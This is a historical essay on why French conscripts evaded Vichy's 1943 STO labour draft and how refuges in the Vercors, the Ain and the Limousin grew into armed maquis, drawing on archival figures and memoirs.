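On 7 June 1943, French and German officials met at the Hôtel Majestic in Paris to discuss a marked drop in departures for Germany. According to De Taillac's summary of the minutes, Michel, of the German military command, complained that nothing the French had tried since the beginning of May was working, and he wanted severe police measures. Laval's chief of staff, Guérard, admitted to some disorder in the French services. He put his hopes in Laval's telegram of 5 June, which gave the regional prefects full powers. These included sanctions against draft evaders and against officials who failed to do their duty, so Vichy evidently saw both groups as a problem by then.

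### How far short the third quota fell

Sauckel had asked for 120,000 workers for May and another 100,000 for June. The number who left each month is uncertain, but Spina counts more than 600,000 forced departures before August 1943. Subtracting those who had left by the end of March leaves about 185,000 for April to July, though rounding and a small overlap between the first two periods could shift this figure by tens of thousands.

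| Period | German demand | Forced departures |
|---|---|---|
| October 1942 to February 1943 | Rest of the first quota; 250,000 more by mid-March | Over 250,000 |
| Six weeks after the law of 16 February | Rest of the second quota | 165,000 |
| April to July 1943 | 120,000 for May, 100,000 for June | About 185,000, by subtraction |
| August 1943 to June 1944 | 500,000 in August; one million in January | Some tens of thousands |

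The third quota may therefore have brought in well over half the workers Germany wanted, though some arrived late. Vichy's overall compliance was still 92 per cent at the start of the summer, so the collapse is better dated to August than to June. Even the August demand tested obedience only briefly, because Speer and Bichelonne, Vichy's minister of industrial production, agreed in mid-September to suspend most transfers.

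Departures fell partly because men refused to go, but Spina writes that Vichy was also running out of men it could take. TIME's *Foreign News* reported in 1943 that police and German troops had raided factories, cafés and theatres for able-bodied men, and that Laval had drafted 21-year-olds who were building German fortifications in France. Moving the 21-year-olds did little for Germany's war effort overall, because they were already working for Germany. According to the Archives du Var, nearly 16,000 men of the class of 1942, meaning those born in 1922, went to Germany from the Chantiers de Jeunesse, camps where Vichy made 20-year-olds from the southern zone serve for eight months. Officials knew where to find these men, and the camps' commander, General de La Porte du Theil, opposed the German demands only from September 1943.

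### The draft reaches the farms

In June 1943 Vichy withdrew the exemption for farmers. Factory workers had complained since the previous autumn that they alone bore the burden of the Relève, and Spina's thesis argues that people at first cared less about avoiding the draft than about making it fall on everybody equally. Drafting farmers' sons met that complaint, but it also turned farmers, who owned the best hiding places in France, against the scheme.

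Until June, farmers who took in runaways from the towns were risking trouble for other people's sons. The June decision to call up farmers' sons meant that their own might also need somewhere to hide. According to Spina, farmers were already disappointed that so few prisoners had come home, and the call-up exasperated them. Farmers had helped evaders earlier, as in Haute-Savoie in March, so the June decision probably widened an existing practice.

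Farmers also needed the labour. According to reports published by the Comité d'histoire, southern villages were already short of workers for the spring sowing in February 1942 because so many farmers were prisoners of war. Vichy was now asking for farmers' sons just before the harvest. A healthy young man who would work for his keep was welcome, and he could eat what the farm produced without showing a ration card. The threat of losing their legal supply of food, which had frightened drafted workers in the autumn of 1942, was therefore much weaker on a farm.

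Evaders still had to find a farm. Resistance networks often took them to one, with help from the mayor, the priest or the schoolteacher, and gave them false papers. This was much cheaper than keeping them in a camp, and the Resistance knew the maquis alone could never take in so many men.

### Help from inside the administration

A summons from this period shows why men needed help before they left home. Musée Voulgre's *Extract from the STO summons received by Abel Brouage in May 1943* ordered Brouage to report to a camp in Limoges before noon on 7 June for a medical examination, and to bring luggage for a possible departure. A man who reported might be sent away without returning home, and Brouage went into hiding in the Lot-et-Garonne, in the south-west. Marc Boyer, whom Vichy also called up in May, took the train to Limoges. He and some comrades thought of slipping away, but the Milice,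 Vichy's paramilitary police, stood on both sides of the train and would not let them open a door.

The medical examination offered one way to avoid departure. Doctors all over France issued false certificates, many through links with the Resistance. Jean Cassou, a labour inspector at Pau, in the south-west, recalled that the French doctor declared everybody ill until the Germans brought in a doctor of their own. Cassou wrote hundreds of certificates, one of which described a Spanish newspaper photographer as an underground miner.

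Clerks also misspelled names, left addresses incomplete and listed fit men as unfit. In Haute-Savoie the inspector Pierre Lamy used his contacts in the draft office to warn men that they had been chosen, or that gendarmes were on their way. Fernand Barbichon, a section head at the Paris labour office, destroyed 8,000 cards before he left his post in June 1943.

Most of these stories come from the officials themselves after the Liberation, and some come from files they compiled to obtain the Resistance medal, so they had good reason to play up what they had done. Letters from the time are better evidence, and de Taillac quotes some from Michel Gratier de Saint-Louis's thesis on the STO in the Rhône, the department around Lyon. In August 1943 the head of the Lyon labour inspectorate ordered his staff to visit firms and check on the young men of the draft classes. He wrote again a week later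 because some of his staff had made too few visits, and a third time four days after that. No inspector in these letters refused an order, but several were plainly doing very little.

Vichy's reorganisations made it easy to do very little. In early 1943 Laval began moving the draft from the labour inspectorate to a new commissariat for the STO, which hired outsiders, some of them keen collaborators. The old labour offices kept the card index of workers, which the newcomers needed to call anyone up. The two services quarrelled so much over it that Laval ordered an inquiry in May. Some of the drop that Michel complained about in June probably resulted from this muddle rather than from patriotism.

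People who wanted to obstruct the draft could exploit the administrative confusion. When the Germans decided in 1943 to take staff from Paris theatres, one office sent each theatre a form to fill in and sent a control slip to a second office, which was to receive the completed form. Jean Isméolari, a Paris labour inspector, recalled after the war that he and his colleagues saved the staff of the Folies Bergère by removing the control slip when it arrived and telling the manager not to return the form, so neither office knew the form was missing.

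### Isméolari's boards and Farge's committee

In March 1943 Isméolari began his larger scheme by setting up appeal boards, which Spina calls review commissions, to hear drafted men who claimed that officials had chosen them wrongly. Each board had two judges, one a labour inspector and the other an engineer from the ministry of industrial production, and both were part of the scheme. Other officials steered drafted men to the boards. The judges then exempted a man or assigned him to a job in France, often based on false papers or a medical opinion that bore no relation to his health. Men already in hiding could come out with valid documents. In July Isméolari persuaded the head of the STO commissariat, Robert Weinmann, to give the boards official powers, on condition that a German officer was always present.

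Spina and de Taillac credit the boards with keeping about 30,000 people out of Germany. A 1953 circular by the minister for veterans raised the figure to 100,000, but it counted irregular job assignments as well as exemptions, and the minister was honouring the men concerned. The lower figure is safer, although Isméolari was one of the main witnesses for the story. Spina adds that nobody denounced him, which is remarkable for an operation with 85 assistants.

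The Resistance set up a national organisation to fight the draft only after departures had begun to fall. On 14 July 1943 the journalist Yves Farge founded the Committee of Action against Deportation in Paris. The secretary of the National Council of the Resistance, which brought together movements, parties and trade unions, had suggested it. Farge paid the groups already fighting the draft, raised money from industrialists and had false papers made in bulk at Montrouge, on the edge of Paris. On 19 August he got an informant, Pierre Cosmi, appointed head of Bichelonne's private office.

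Farge's committee cannot have caused a drop that German officials were already discussing on 7 June. It could help evaders stay hidden, since a man without papers risked arrest at every check. The most famous attacks on the draft came later still, when few men were leaving anyway. In September communist partisans in Paris killed Julius Ritter, Sauckel's representative in France, without knowing who he was, and in February 1944 a member of the committee burned 200,000 census cards.

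### Why each refusal made the next one safer

Haute-Savoie had given other men an example to follow. In the summer, the growing number of evaders also lowered each man's risk of getting caught, so evasion took less courage. Suppose a gendarmerie post can search for ten men a week. If twenty men are hiding in its district, each has an even chance of a visit that week. If two hundred are hiding, the chance falls to one in twenty, even if the gendarmes work just as hard.

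The authorities kept ordering searches for evaders. EHRI, an online catalogue of European archives, lists an order to the southern prefects on 12 March 1943, a circular to prefects on 28 May, one from the regional prefect of Rouen on 25 June and one to the southern zone on 1 July. The repetition suggests that the earlier orders had achieved little, although new call-ups also produced new men to look for.

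Evaders who were arrested were not always sent to Germany either. André Poupeau, one of the officials who examined their files at a Paris barracks, claimed that his team had sent only 161 men to Germany out of 10,483 arrested, even though his chief had promised to base promotions on the number of men sent. The claim is hard to accept at face value. But even if the true number was ten times higher, about six in seven of the men arrested in Paris still avoided Germany.

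Men probably also felt less guilty about refusing by then. In the autumn of 1942, a man who ran away knew that an older workmate with children might be sent in his place. When Vichy called up whole age classes, the other men on the list were his own age and had been liable from the start. Once many of them had gone into hiding, a man who reported for his train may have felt foolish rather than dutiful.

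The farmers, doctors and clerks who helped evaders were also safer when more men were hiding. If half the farms in a village sheltered someone, an informer would have had to denounce many of his neighbours rather than a single household.

### Counting the evaders

Spina puts the number of evaders at nearly 250,000, replacing an older total of 200,000. By his count, three-quarters hid on farms and between a sixth and a fifth joined a maquis, or up to a quarter if the older total is right. His figures for farms, homes and the maquis add up to slightly more than his total, but they are rounded, and many men must have moved between farms and camps.

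Estimates made at the time are roughly compatible with Spina's. Favereau-Brozen thought that a third of evaders wanted to fight and that this third amounted to nearly 50,000 men in the northern zone, which implies about 150,000 evaders there. In January 1944 the Communist Party claimed to be looking after 26,059 evaders, split almost evenly between north and south. That would be about a tenth of Spina's total, and the party had an interest in looking well organised. Some evaders left the country, and they made up half of the people who escaped from France during the war.

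The totals differ partly because "evader" had no single meaning. Laval's circular of 4 June 1943 distinguished the *réfractaire*, who had registered for the draft and then disobeyed an order, from the *insoumis*, who had never registered. A count based on unanswered summonses would miss the second group. Workers who came home on leave complicate the totals more. Spina writes that more than 100,000 of them used their leave to avoid going back. If his total includes them all, about two evaders in five had obeyed their first summons and refused to return after working in Germany.

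After the war the French state issued a little over 108,000 evader cards, less than half of Spina's total. According to *Titre de reconnaissance de la Nation*, a parliamentary question by the deputy François Lamy, a law of 22 August 1950 recognised evasion as an act of resistance. To qualify, a man must have evaded the draft or escaped from his assigned workplace, and lived outside the laws of the time. A man with valid papers from Isméolari's boards would have struggled to meet the last condition. Others had died, had no proof or saw no point in applying. The number of cards is therefore a minimum for the number of evaders, and the cards don't show where men hid or when they decided to hide.

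### The Rhône and other places

In the Rhône, according to Spina, industrial workers made up 58.9 per cent of the people drafted but 67.5 per cent of the evaders, which means they were about 45 per cent more likely to evade than other draftees. Workers also made up 74.5 per cent of the evaders who went on to join the Resistance, and this share grew over time. The high proportion of workers is surprising because most evaders hid on farms, where farmers' sons already lived.

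Lyon's recent history may explain why so many of its evaders were workers. The authorities had been drafting the city's workers since October 1942, when staff at the Oullins railway depots went on strike, so by the summer of 1943 workers knew how call-ups worked and whom to ask for help. The unions and the Communist Party also had more members in factories than anywhere else. Students and shop assistants may have had a better chance of avoiding the draft legally, which would keep them out of the evader figures.

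Evasion varied by region. In the Aube, east of Paris, a contingent of 2,200 was already more than 700 men short on 15 March 1943, when departures nationwide were at their height. De Taillac attributes the shortfall to a labour inspector who destroyed lists with the prefect's silent agreement. Brittany had the most evaders of any region. Lorraine, on the German border, had long been compliant. *Rafle et déportation pour le STO à Nancy en 1943*, a page by the French broadcasting archive INA, puts departures from the part of Lorraine that Germany had not annexed at 24,500 and dates the growth of evasion there to March 1943.

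In the Nord, which the German command in Brussels controlled, one former labour inspector remembered conscription having far higher yields than elsewhere. He attributed this to the absence of French labour inspectors from the operation, an explanation that reflects well on his own profession. The number of German police and soldiers may have mattered more.

### Tunis, Sicily and the fall of Mussolini

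The landings in Sicily and the fall of Mussolini, both in July, came too late to explain the drop that the Majestic meeting discussed. The Allied victory in Tunisia is harder to rule out, because it came in the same weeks that the third quota began.

In the spring of 1943, people seem to have demonstrated in response to the immediate threat of departures more than to news of the war. In March, when trains were leaving and the fighting in Tunisia was still undecided, large crowds turned out in several towns. The Resistance called its first united national demonstration against the STO for 1 May, when the Axis army in Tunisia was close to defeat, but it was a fiasco. Spina attributes this to a lull in departures and the lack of any local train to protest against. Hope of an early end to the war could have counted for more in the decision to hide, since hiding lasted much longer than a demonstration.

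The conduct of officials fits better with the explanation that people expected an Allied victory. According to Spina, civil servants, policemen and gendarmes largely stopped hunting evaders in the second half of 1943 and often allied themselves with the Resistance. Few of them had reason to fear a labour summons themselves, but Mussolini's fall showed them how quickly a government allied to Germany could disappear.

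De Taillac notes that labour inspectors dared to do more for drafted men once the new commissariat had taken over the draft, because the inspectors were then under less pressure from prefects and German officers. The Comité d'histoire's introduction to the prefects' reports describes officials who slowed things down or played a double game while hoping for a compromise peace. Many of them dreaded an Allied invasion because it would bring fighting and disorder. Such an official could lose a file without believing in, or even wanting, an outright Allied victory.

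Officials had local enemies to fear as well as the Allied armies. Cassou recalled that the head of the STO at Pau, an enthusiast who wanted to send everybody to Germany, once opened a drawer to show him a pistol. Two days later a cyclist shot the man as he left his office. Even without the news from Sicily, his successor could see from the shooting that being zealous was dangerous.

If Allied victories did make officials less willing to enforce the draft, they affected conscripts indirectly as well. In August, town hall officials would have warned even a farmer's son who gave no thought to the war, the doctor would have declared him unfit, and the gendarmes would not have come for him. He would still have hidden because of the summons, but his risk depended on how other people expected the war to go.

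## From refuge to armed group in the Vercors, the Ain and the Limousin

Most evaders spent 1943 working on farms, and even the minority who joined a maquis had usually gone there to hide. By November, some 200 maquisards were marching in uniform through a French town. Maquis grew from refuges into armed groups in different ways in different regions. The Vercors is a limestone plateau south-west of Grenoble, with cliffs on almost every side. The Ain is a department of wooded hills between Lyon and Switzerland, and the Limousin is cattle country around Limoges, far from the Alps. All three took in men evading the same draft, but the people who received them had very different plans.

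### Ambel and the Vercors camps

The founders of the Vercors maquis were not running from the draft themselves. Eugène Samuel, a doctor from the Paris region, had moved to Villard-de-Lans, where his wife ran the pharmacy. He got to know Léon Martin, a former mayor of Grenoble and one of the eighty members of parliament who had voted against giving Pétain full powers in 1940. According to Dereymez's *Les origines du Vercors résistant*, Martin's friends in Grenoble mainly wanted to rebuild the Socialist Party in secret. After they joined the resistance movement Franc-Tireur, they began finding lodgings for people whom Vichy was pursuing. Vercors Résistance's *The resistant Vercors* lists a banker, a hotelier, a tax collector and a farmer among the first nine resisters at Villard-de-Lans. They had little to fear from the 1942 draft, which fell mostly on factory workers.

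The draft left many more people in need of shelter. Victor Huillier, whose family ran a coach company, had bought a third of the Ambel farm with three friends, and his forestry firm leased the rest. The firm cut wood for the gas generators that powered vehicles when there was no petrol. A man hiding at Ambel could therefore pass as a forestry worker.

Accounts of when the refuge opened range from September 1942 to 6 February 1943. Veterans cared about the date because several groups claimed to be the first maquis in France. The date also affects explanations of why the refuge opened, since a September opening could not have been a response to the Allied landings in North Africa that November. Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Typologie, sociologie et origine des camps* gives two precise dates, 19 December and 6 January. The December date agrees with Spina's account and is probably the safest.

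Valot (1988), in *Ambel, premier maquis de France ?*, recalled about a hundred young men living at Ambel that winter on salt beef, hazelnuts and spring water. People in Bouvante, the village below, warned of danger by switching the electric light off and on three times, and everybody left the farm until the danger had passed. Valot was speaking at a commemoration 45 years later, and a hundred seems too many, because only about 300 men in total joined the Vercors camps during 1943. In the spring, professional woodcutters came to supervise the evaders, who felled beeches and sent the trunks down to the valley by aerial cable.

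Franc-Tireur had to open more camps after the STO law. In the Isère, only about 500 of the 1,265 young men summoned in the first month left, although doctors must have exempted some of the others. By about March there were eight camps on the Vercors plateau, including two that the rival movement Combat had set up. Aimé Pupin, who ran the camps for Franc-Tireur, regarded the Vercors as his movement's property. After the Italians had twice driven Combat's men off the Saint-Ange plateau, he took the men in but would not let Combat keep running them.

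The best evidence of who came is the roll of camp C3, near Autrans, which its leader, Roméo Secchi, drew up with dates of birth and arrival. Of the 40 men on it, 26 were evading the STO and six the Relève. Nineteen were workers and none were farmers, since a farmer's son had little reason to live in a forestry hut.

| Period | Arrivals at C3 | Labour draft | War events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 1943 | 3 | Second Sauckel action; STO law | German surrender at Stalingrad |
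| March to May 1943 | 17 | Mass departures; third Sauckel action | Allies take Tunis |
| June and July 1943 | 3 | Farmers and students lose their exemptions | Landings in Sicily; fall of Mussolini |
| August and September 1943 | 5 | Germany asks for 500,000 more; most transfers then stop | Italian armistice |
| October to December 1943 | 0 | Few departures | |
| January to May 1944 | 12 | Fourth Sauckel action | |

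Arrivals at camp C3 followed the call-ups much more closely than the war news. Seventeen men came in the three months when the STO took the most people from the region, and only three in June and July, when the Allies landed in Sicily and Mussolini fell. Nobody came in the last three months of 1943. But C3 was one small camp, and its numbers also depended on how many men it could feed. The roll runs to the end of May 1944 and seems to list only men who were still there, so it probably leaves out those who came and went. Three men are listed as arriving in January 1943, a month before the camp existed, so they must have started at Ambel or somewhere similar.

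### A plan for the plateau

Pierre Dalloz, an architect and mountaineer, had been thinking since 1941 about how soldiers could use the Vercors, a plateau surrounded by cliffs. In December 1942 he wrote a short note on the subject, and in January he gave it to his friend Yves Farge, who promised to show it to Jean Moulin. Le Ray (1993) recounts in *Le Projet militaire* that Farge returned a week later with money and told Dalloz that Moulin was delighted and that he should start work. According to Spina, Farge was also funding and feeding the evaders already on the plateau. On 12 March he sent four Resistance leaders into the Alps to look for more farms, and all four walked into a police trap when they returned to Lyon.

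Dalloz was counting on an Allied landing on the Mediterranean coast. His plan was for about 7,500 airborne troops to come down on the plateau, far behind the German front. The maquis would protect them while they assembled, then guide them into the valleys of the Isère and the Rhône to cut the roads and railways the Germans needed. General Charles Delestraint, the head of the Armée secrète, took the plan to London in February. On the 25th Dalloz's group heard the signal of approval on the BBC: "The mountaineers must continue to climb the peaks."

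Dalloz's team and Franc-Tireur first made contact over supplies for the camps and soon merged. Dalloz needed 400 to 450 fighters on site, and Franc-Tireur had young men with little to do but cut wood. Dalloz also needed officers. The last French commander of the Grenoble garrison refused outright, so Dalloz approached fellow mountaineers, among them Alain Le Ray, a lieutenant who had escaped from the German prison at Colditz in 1941.

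In the spring of 1943 the evaders were far from being soldiers. Raffin, in *L'armement des premiers camps frise le ridicule*, describes men learning to strip and reassemble a few 1892-model revolvers blindfolded, because there was almost no ammunition to fire. In May a schoolteacher named Gayabet, a local Franc-Tireur leader, said the men must learn to ambush lorries and hold a mountain pass. When asked about weapons, he admitted that they had almost none. The Italians chased the men from camp to camp, and some of those already driven out of Ambel decided to go home.

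On 26 May a bungled raid at Mens, south of the plateau, led the Italian secret police to Pupin and most of Franc-Tireur's leaders in the Vercors. Farge and Dalloz had to leave. Le Ray took over the military side and Eugène Chavant, a Grenoble socialist, the civilian one. Delestraint told Le Ray to continue with the plan but to take as few risks as possible. The camps spent the rest of 1943 on chores, patrols, training and waiting, and the first Allied parachute drop did not come until 13 November. By the end of the winter, C3 had become a competent mountain unit that trained men from other camps, but it had hardly fought.

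### Romans-Petit's small camps in the Ain

In the Ain, the market gardener Marcel Démia was already hiding evaders on remote farms when Henri Petit, later known as Romans-Petit, arrived from Saint-Étienne at the end of 1942. The men were living in twos and threes around a few hill villages. Petit found more farmers to take them in and encouraged the evaders to look for work. The local Armée secrète wanted a professional soldier to take charge, but none of the department's demobilised officers volunteered, so the job went to Romans-Petit.

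On the night of 9 June 1943 he met about twenty men who had been camping on a hill called Mont de l'Avocat under corrugated iron and branches. He was afraid they would lose heart, so he moved them to Les Gorges, an abandoned farm at the bottom of a ravine. He had no money to feed anybody else. Evaders who had work stayed with the farmers and craftsmen who employed them, and he kept in touch with them.

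Les Gorges also housed a school for future camp leaders, which opened in April or June, depending on the account, and closed at the end of July. After a forbidden Bastille Day celebration, the men who had attended the school went out to run new camps across the department. Romans-Petit limited each camp to 60 men, a group small enough to scatter quickly and be fed by a few farms. From September, all new recruits had to go through a reception camp near Nantua, where staff questioned them to keep out Vichy informers and tested their fitness. Those accepted trained for a month.

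The maquis raided Vichy depots for much of what their camps needed. On 10 September they emptied a depot at Artemare belonging to the Chantiers de Jeunesse, Vichy's youth camps, and took the uniforms. Later that month an officer named Henri Girousse let himself be locked into the army supply depot at Bourg-en-Bresse overnight to note where everything was. The next evening his men loaded ten tons of stores into lorries in under twenty minutes.

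Weapons were harder to get because the British doubted that the maquis had enough discipline. The Special Operations Executive, the British agency for sabotage and resistance abroad, had decided to send only a minimum of arms. In September it sent officers to inspect eight camps in the Alps and the Ain. A drop on 3 November delivered 197 submachine guns and 50 pistols to the Resistance in the Ain. Allied plans for the region probably also influenced deliveries, but an orderly camp clearly had a better chance of getting guns than a disorganised group of hungry men.

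On 11 November, the anniversary of the 1918 armistice, about 200 maquisards in the stolen uniforms marched through Oyonnax to the war memorial. Their wreath bore the words "From tomorrow's victors to those of 14–18". Romans-Petit wanted to show townspeople that the maquis were soldiers, because Pétain was calling them terrorists. The gendarmes of Nantua and the Oyonnax police helped, and London radio reported the parade. The number of marchers was about two-fifths of the Ain maquis's end-of-year strength of 485 men.

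The inscription shows that Romans-Petit expected an Allied victory, or at least wanted people to expect one. We can't tell from it when the men behind the wreath had come to expect one. Most had been in hiding for months by then.

### Guingouin and the farmers of the Limousin

Georges Guingouin went underground in April 1941, almost two years before the STO law. The law did not apply to him because he was born in 1913, according to Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Georges Guingouin*. He was the teacher at Saint-Gilles-les-Forêts, in the Haute-Vienne, and had led the Communist Party in the district of Eymoutiers. He began calling for resistance in August 1940. Theatrum Belli's *In memoriam Georges Guingouin* reports that he lived in makeshift shelters, where he produced propaganda, and that people called him the madman of the woods.

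To get food, he stole a stock of ration cards from a town hall on 1 October 1941. His men also attacked cattle transports to feed the maquis, according to Wikipedia's *Maquis du Limousin*, so the meat came from shipments the farmers were losing anyway.

Guingouin also blew up farm machinery. Hay requisitioned for Germany had to go by rail, and loose hay is too bulky to send far, so without a baler much of it stayed in the barn. Chemins de mémoire's *The Resistance in the Haute-Vienne department* dates the destruction of the baler at Eymoutiers to 13 December 1942. Guingouin attacked threshing machines too. According to Theatrum Belli, the sabotage limited what Germany could take and won him accomplices among the farmers. Farmers who needed their own grain threshed may have felt differently, but villagers had more reason to shelter a stranger who had already saved their winter fodder.

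On the night of 12 to 13 March 1943, Guingouin's group blew up the railway viaduct at Bussy-Varache, between Eymoutiers and Limoges, shortly before a train of drafted workers was due to leave. The train only had to take another route. Spina thinks the aim was to encourage men to refuse the draft. The underground newspaper *Combat* printed a photograph of the damage in May without naming those responsible. Saboteurs also attacked the Wattelez factory near Limoges that month.

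The draft turned this small group into a large maquis within the FTP, the armed organisation of the Communist Party. Few of the young evaders can have joined out of support for the party. Spina writes that the FTP often hid its politics from recruits, some of whom were shocked to learn of them when the police arrested them. The Armée secrète had a rival network in the upper Corrèze, elsewhere in the Limousin. According to Réseau Alliance's *Sédentaires, réfractaires et maquisards* (2026), the network's leaders were a few regular officers and reserve officers who included nearly all the local teachers. Teachers were well placed to lead because they knew every family in a village and many had military training.

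Guingouin's reputation is divided. A summary of Fabrice Grenard's biography, in the catalogue of Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, describes two legends, one of the first maquisard in France and the other of a savage gang leader who ruled his territory by terror. Much of the argument concerns what he did around the Liberation. His long survival in farming country suggests that many people were protecting him in 1943, and he himself spoke of "the friendship of their silence", though fear could also have kept some of them quiet.

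### The maquis service and the argument over when to fight

By the summer of 1943 there were roughly 25,000 maquisards in France. Frenay had founded the Service national maquis at Easter to find the camps, supply them and turn evaders into soldiers. Favereau-Brozen, the service's northern head, complained that the newcomers knew nothing of secret life and were badly disrupting his small, experienced groups.

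The service needed instructors above all. A branch called Périclès, under Robert Soulage, ran schools to train them, much as Romans-Petit had done at Les Gorges. In the Vercors, travelling teams under Hubert Beuve-Méry gave the men political instruction. Spina stresses that all this took many months. The service also had enemies inside the Resistance. Farge, whose committee was fighting the draft, wanted a say over the maquis and quarrelled with the service's head, Michel Brault, who left for London. The service disappeared in the spring of 1944.

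Resistance leaders also disagreed about what the men should be training for. Theatrum Belli's *Maquis et maquisards*, a review of a history by Stéphane Simonnet, describes the main positions. De Gaulle's staff came to favour gathering large forces in natural fortresses like the Vercors. These forces would stay quiet until the Allies landed, then attack the Germans from behind. Frenay preferred mobile groups of about thirty. The Armée secrète and the officers of the old army wanted to wait for the Allies, while the FTP wanted small bands to start sabotage and ambushes at once.

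The communists made immediate action a condition of working with the army's resisters. According to a testimony published by X-Résistance, a history group of École polytechnique graduates, Georges Marrane, the party's delegate in the southern zone, insisted on this at a first meeting in February 1943 and rejected London's instruction, "Be alert, but don't move."

The maquis had good reasons to delay attacks. An attack could lead German troops to target unarmed men and the villages that fed them, and would use up weapons the Allies might need later. Spina credits the maquis with only about 2 per cent of German losses in France in 1944, so attacks in 1943 were unlikely to shorten the war. But young men left idle for a year might drift home, and those who stayed would enter their first battle without experience. London also wanted evidence that a group could fight before sending it arms, which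 was hard for an unarmed group to provide.

Romans-Petit's raids on depots gave his men practice and supplied them with boots and food from Vichy stores, without requiring them to kill anybody. Maquis elsewhere did the same. In the Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Hiver 1943*, a leader in the Drôme remembers that most of his men had joined in summer clothes, so when the snow came he took eighteen of them to rob a youth camp.

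### Theft, reprisals and the villages

At first, farmers could easily supply a maquis of a dozen men who cut wood and paid for their potatoes, and some of the men were local. Gendarmes often helped too. In the Vercors, the whole brigade at La Chapelle later received the Resistance Medal for its support. On 28 June 1943, Vichy sent 72 riot police to search the Retord plateau, in the Ain, with gendarmes from Brénod as guides. The gendarmes led them to a farm that the maquis had left three months earlier.

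Camps turned to theft when they ran out of money or their leaders lost control. Simonnet's history describes raids on tobacconists, post offices and tax offices, as well as bandits who called themselves maquis. A farmer who lost a pig to armed men at night couldn't easily tell whether they were maquisards or bandits. Maquis leaders punished the false maquis themselves because they depended on the goodwill that the thieves were destroying. Leadership also mattered because even genuine evaders stole when they were badly led.

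Reprisals did more harm than theft. Spina observes that the public readily accepted the maquis as a refuge but was much less comfortable with one that fought, since many people feared German revenge, civil war or a communist uprising. In the Ain, German troops surrounded Nantua on 14 December, a month after the parade, shot the doctor Émile Mercier and deported 150 men aged 18 to 50. They then killed the mayor of Oyonnax, Paul Maréchal, and his deputy. The Germans had lost no men or equipment in the parade, but they had seen the French police helping with it.

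Many of the men taken at Nantua were well outside the STO classes. Older married men who had been able to regard the maquis as a problem for other families could now lose their freedom because of what the maquisards did. After another German operation in February 1944, a Resistance agent reported to London that most people in the Ain no longer wanted to hear about the maquis. He added that the farmers had still told the Germans nothing.

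The agent was writing to people who might send arms, so he had a reason to praise the farmers but not to invent their resentment. By this time, villagers' silence did not necessarily mean that they supported the maquis. They may have kept quiet out of loyalty to neighbours, dislike of the Germans or fear of what the maquis did to informers.

### Recruits who had never received a summons

Eight of the 40 men on C3's roll were not draft evaders. Three were soldiers from the small army that the armistice had let Vichy keep. The others were two foreigners, a Jew, a runaway from the Chantiers de Jeunesse and a man whom the Resistance had called up. The soldiers had a different motive from the draft evaders. When the Germans occupied the southern zone in November 1942 and the army dissolved, Lieutenant Narcisse Geyer took some of his cavalrymen into the forest in response to the end of their regiment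 rather than to a labour quota. They moved to the Vercors about a year later.

Jews and political fugitives had used the Vercors as a refuge before the draft existed. A draft evader could still report for his train and expect to work in a factory, whereas a Jew who reported to the authorities risked deportation and death. The coercion explanation applies even more strongly to these earlier fugitives, but they were not fleeing labour conscription, so historians cannot use their presence to measure the effect of the STO.

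Foreigners often had less to lose by fighting and more experience of it. Four Spanish Republicans, exiles from the civil war Franco won in 1939, were working on a farm near Mont de l'Avocat when they joined the camp there. Weber, in *Hitting and running*, points out that such refugees had no place in either Vichy's France or Hitler's Europe. He quotes an estimate of 18,000 Polish immigrants in the Resistance, 4 per cent of all the Poles in France, and calculates that the same rate among the French would have produced one and a half million resisters. Weber warns that figures for the Resistance are doubtful in general, but the gap between the Polish and French rates is too large for bad counting alone to explain.

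Some of these recruits were already resisters. Finnemore (2013), in *Hidden from View*, traces how immigrant groups organised by the communists moved from the towns to the rural maquis during 1943. She asks whether the apparent growth of the Resistance that year was partly due to existing groups relocating. C3's roll suggests that such moves explain little of the growth in the Vercors, where four men in five came because of the draft.

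The people who did the most dangerous work in 1943 were rarely evaders. According to Spina, the squads that specialised in sabotage and assassination consisted of older activists who had done their military service. Members of the Clermont-Ferrand squad known as the Vampires were aged about 28 to 30, and hardly any were evading the STO. A 21-year-old evader had probably never fired a rifle, because France had stopped calling up conscripts for the army after its defeat.

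### Why men came and why they stayed

The draft explains why most of the men came. German officers in France joked that the Armée secrète should be renamed the Sauckel Army, since Sauckel was the maquis's best recruiting sergeant. They disliked Sauckel and were glad to blame him, but C3's arrival dates support their claim. Spina even writes that without the STO there would have been no maquis. Guingouin is an exception, although he attracted few followers for two years. He began when Germany seemed to be winning, so the expectation of an Allied victory does not explain his decision either. He acted because of his politics and because the police were looking for him.

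Coming to a camp did not make anyone a fighter. The men who went home from C3 in the spring of 1943 left because the Italians kept finding them and they had no guns to fire back with, even though they were still liable for the STO and the news from Tunisia was good. Camps that kept their men had regular food, somewhere safe to move to and a leader who gave them something to do. In each of the three regions, that leader had arrived for his own reasons, either before the STO or independently of it.

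The camps may have selected fighters rather than made them, if men who wanted to fight chose the camps and men who only wanted to hide chose the farms. This was certainly true of the Ain after September, when the reception camp was turning people away. It was less true in June, when Romans-Petit moved the men from Mont de l'Avocat into Les Gorges and left others on farms because he could not afford to feed them. Both groups faced the same war and draft, and his food budget strongly influenced which men received training. Some of the men left on farms probably joined later, so the comparison is only suggestive.

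Belief in an Allied victory mattered more once a man was in a camp. Dalloz's plan depended on an Allied landing, and a recruit who thought Germany would hold France for ten years had little reason to learn how to guard a landing ground. The prospect of a landing made months of chores and blindfold revolver practice worth putting up with, but each month without one made the wait harder to bear. Spina notes that over the following winter, those who had come only to escape the STO were often the first to leave.

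Men could also stay because they had no safe way back. An evader who had cut wood at Ambel could go home, accept an amnesty and claim that he had been helping on a farm, but a man who had robbed the depot at Bourg-en-Bresse or marched through Oyonnax in front of a crowd could not count on that. He might have left home to avoid a factory in the Ruhr, but by December the police wanted him for a much more serious offence, whether or not Germany was still asking for workers.

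## What happened when the demand for labour fell

In the autumn of 1943, young Frenchmen became much less likely to be sent to work in German factories. Germany also became more likely to lose the war, as Italy had surrendered in September and the Red Army was pushing west across Ukraine. The camps should have begun to empty if men were living there only to escape the draft, but gone on filling if they were there because they expected an Allied victory. According to Spina, the maquis lost between a quarter and half of its men over the winter, then started growing again in the spring.

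### The Speer–Bichelonne agreement

Speer, the armaments minister, had decided that deportation lost him more workers in France than it brought to Germany. In his testimony of 20 June 1946, published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, he said that 400,000 workers had gone from France to Germany while the number working for Germany inside France had fallen by 450,000. Police raids also drove people into the woods and strengthened the resistance. Speer was on trial for his part in the forced labour programme and wanted the judges to believe he had stopped the deportations. But his ministry was already making much the same argument in documents from 1944, so he did not invent it for the court.

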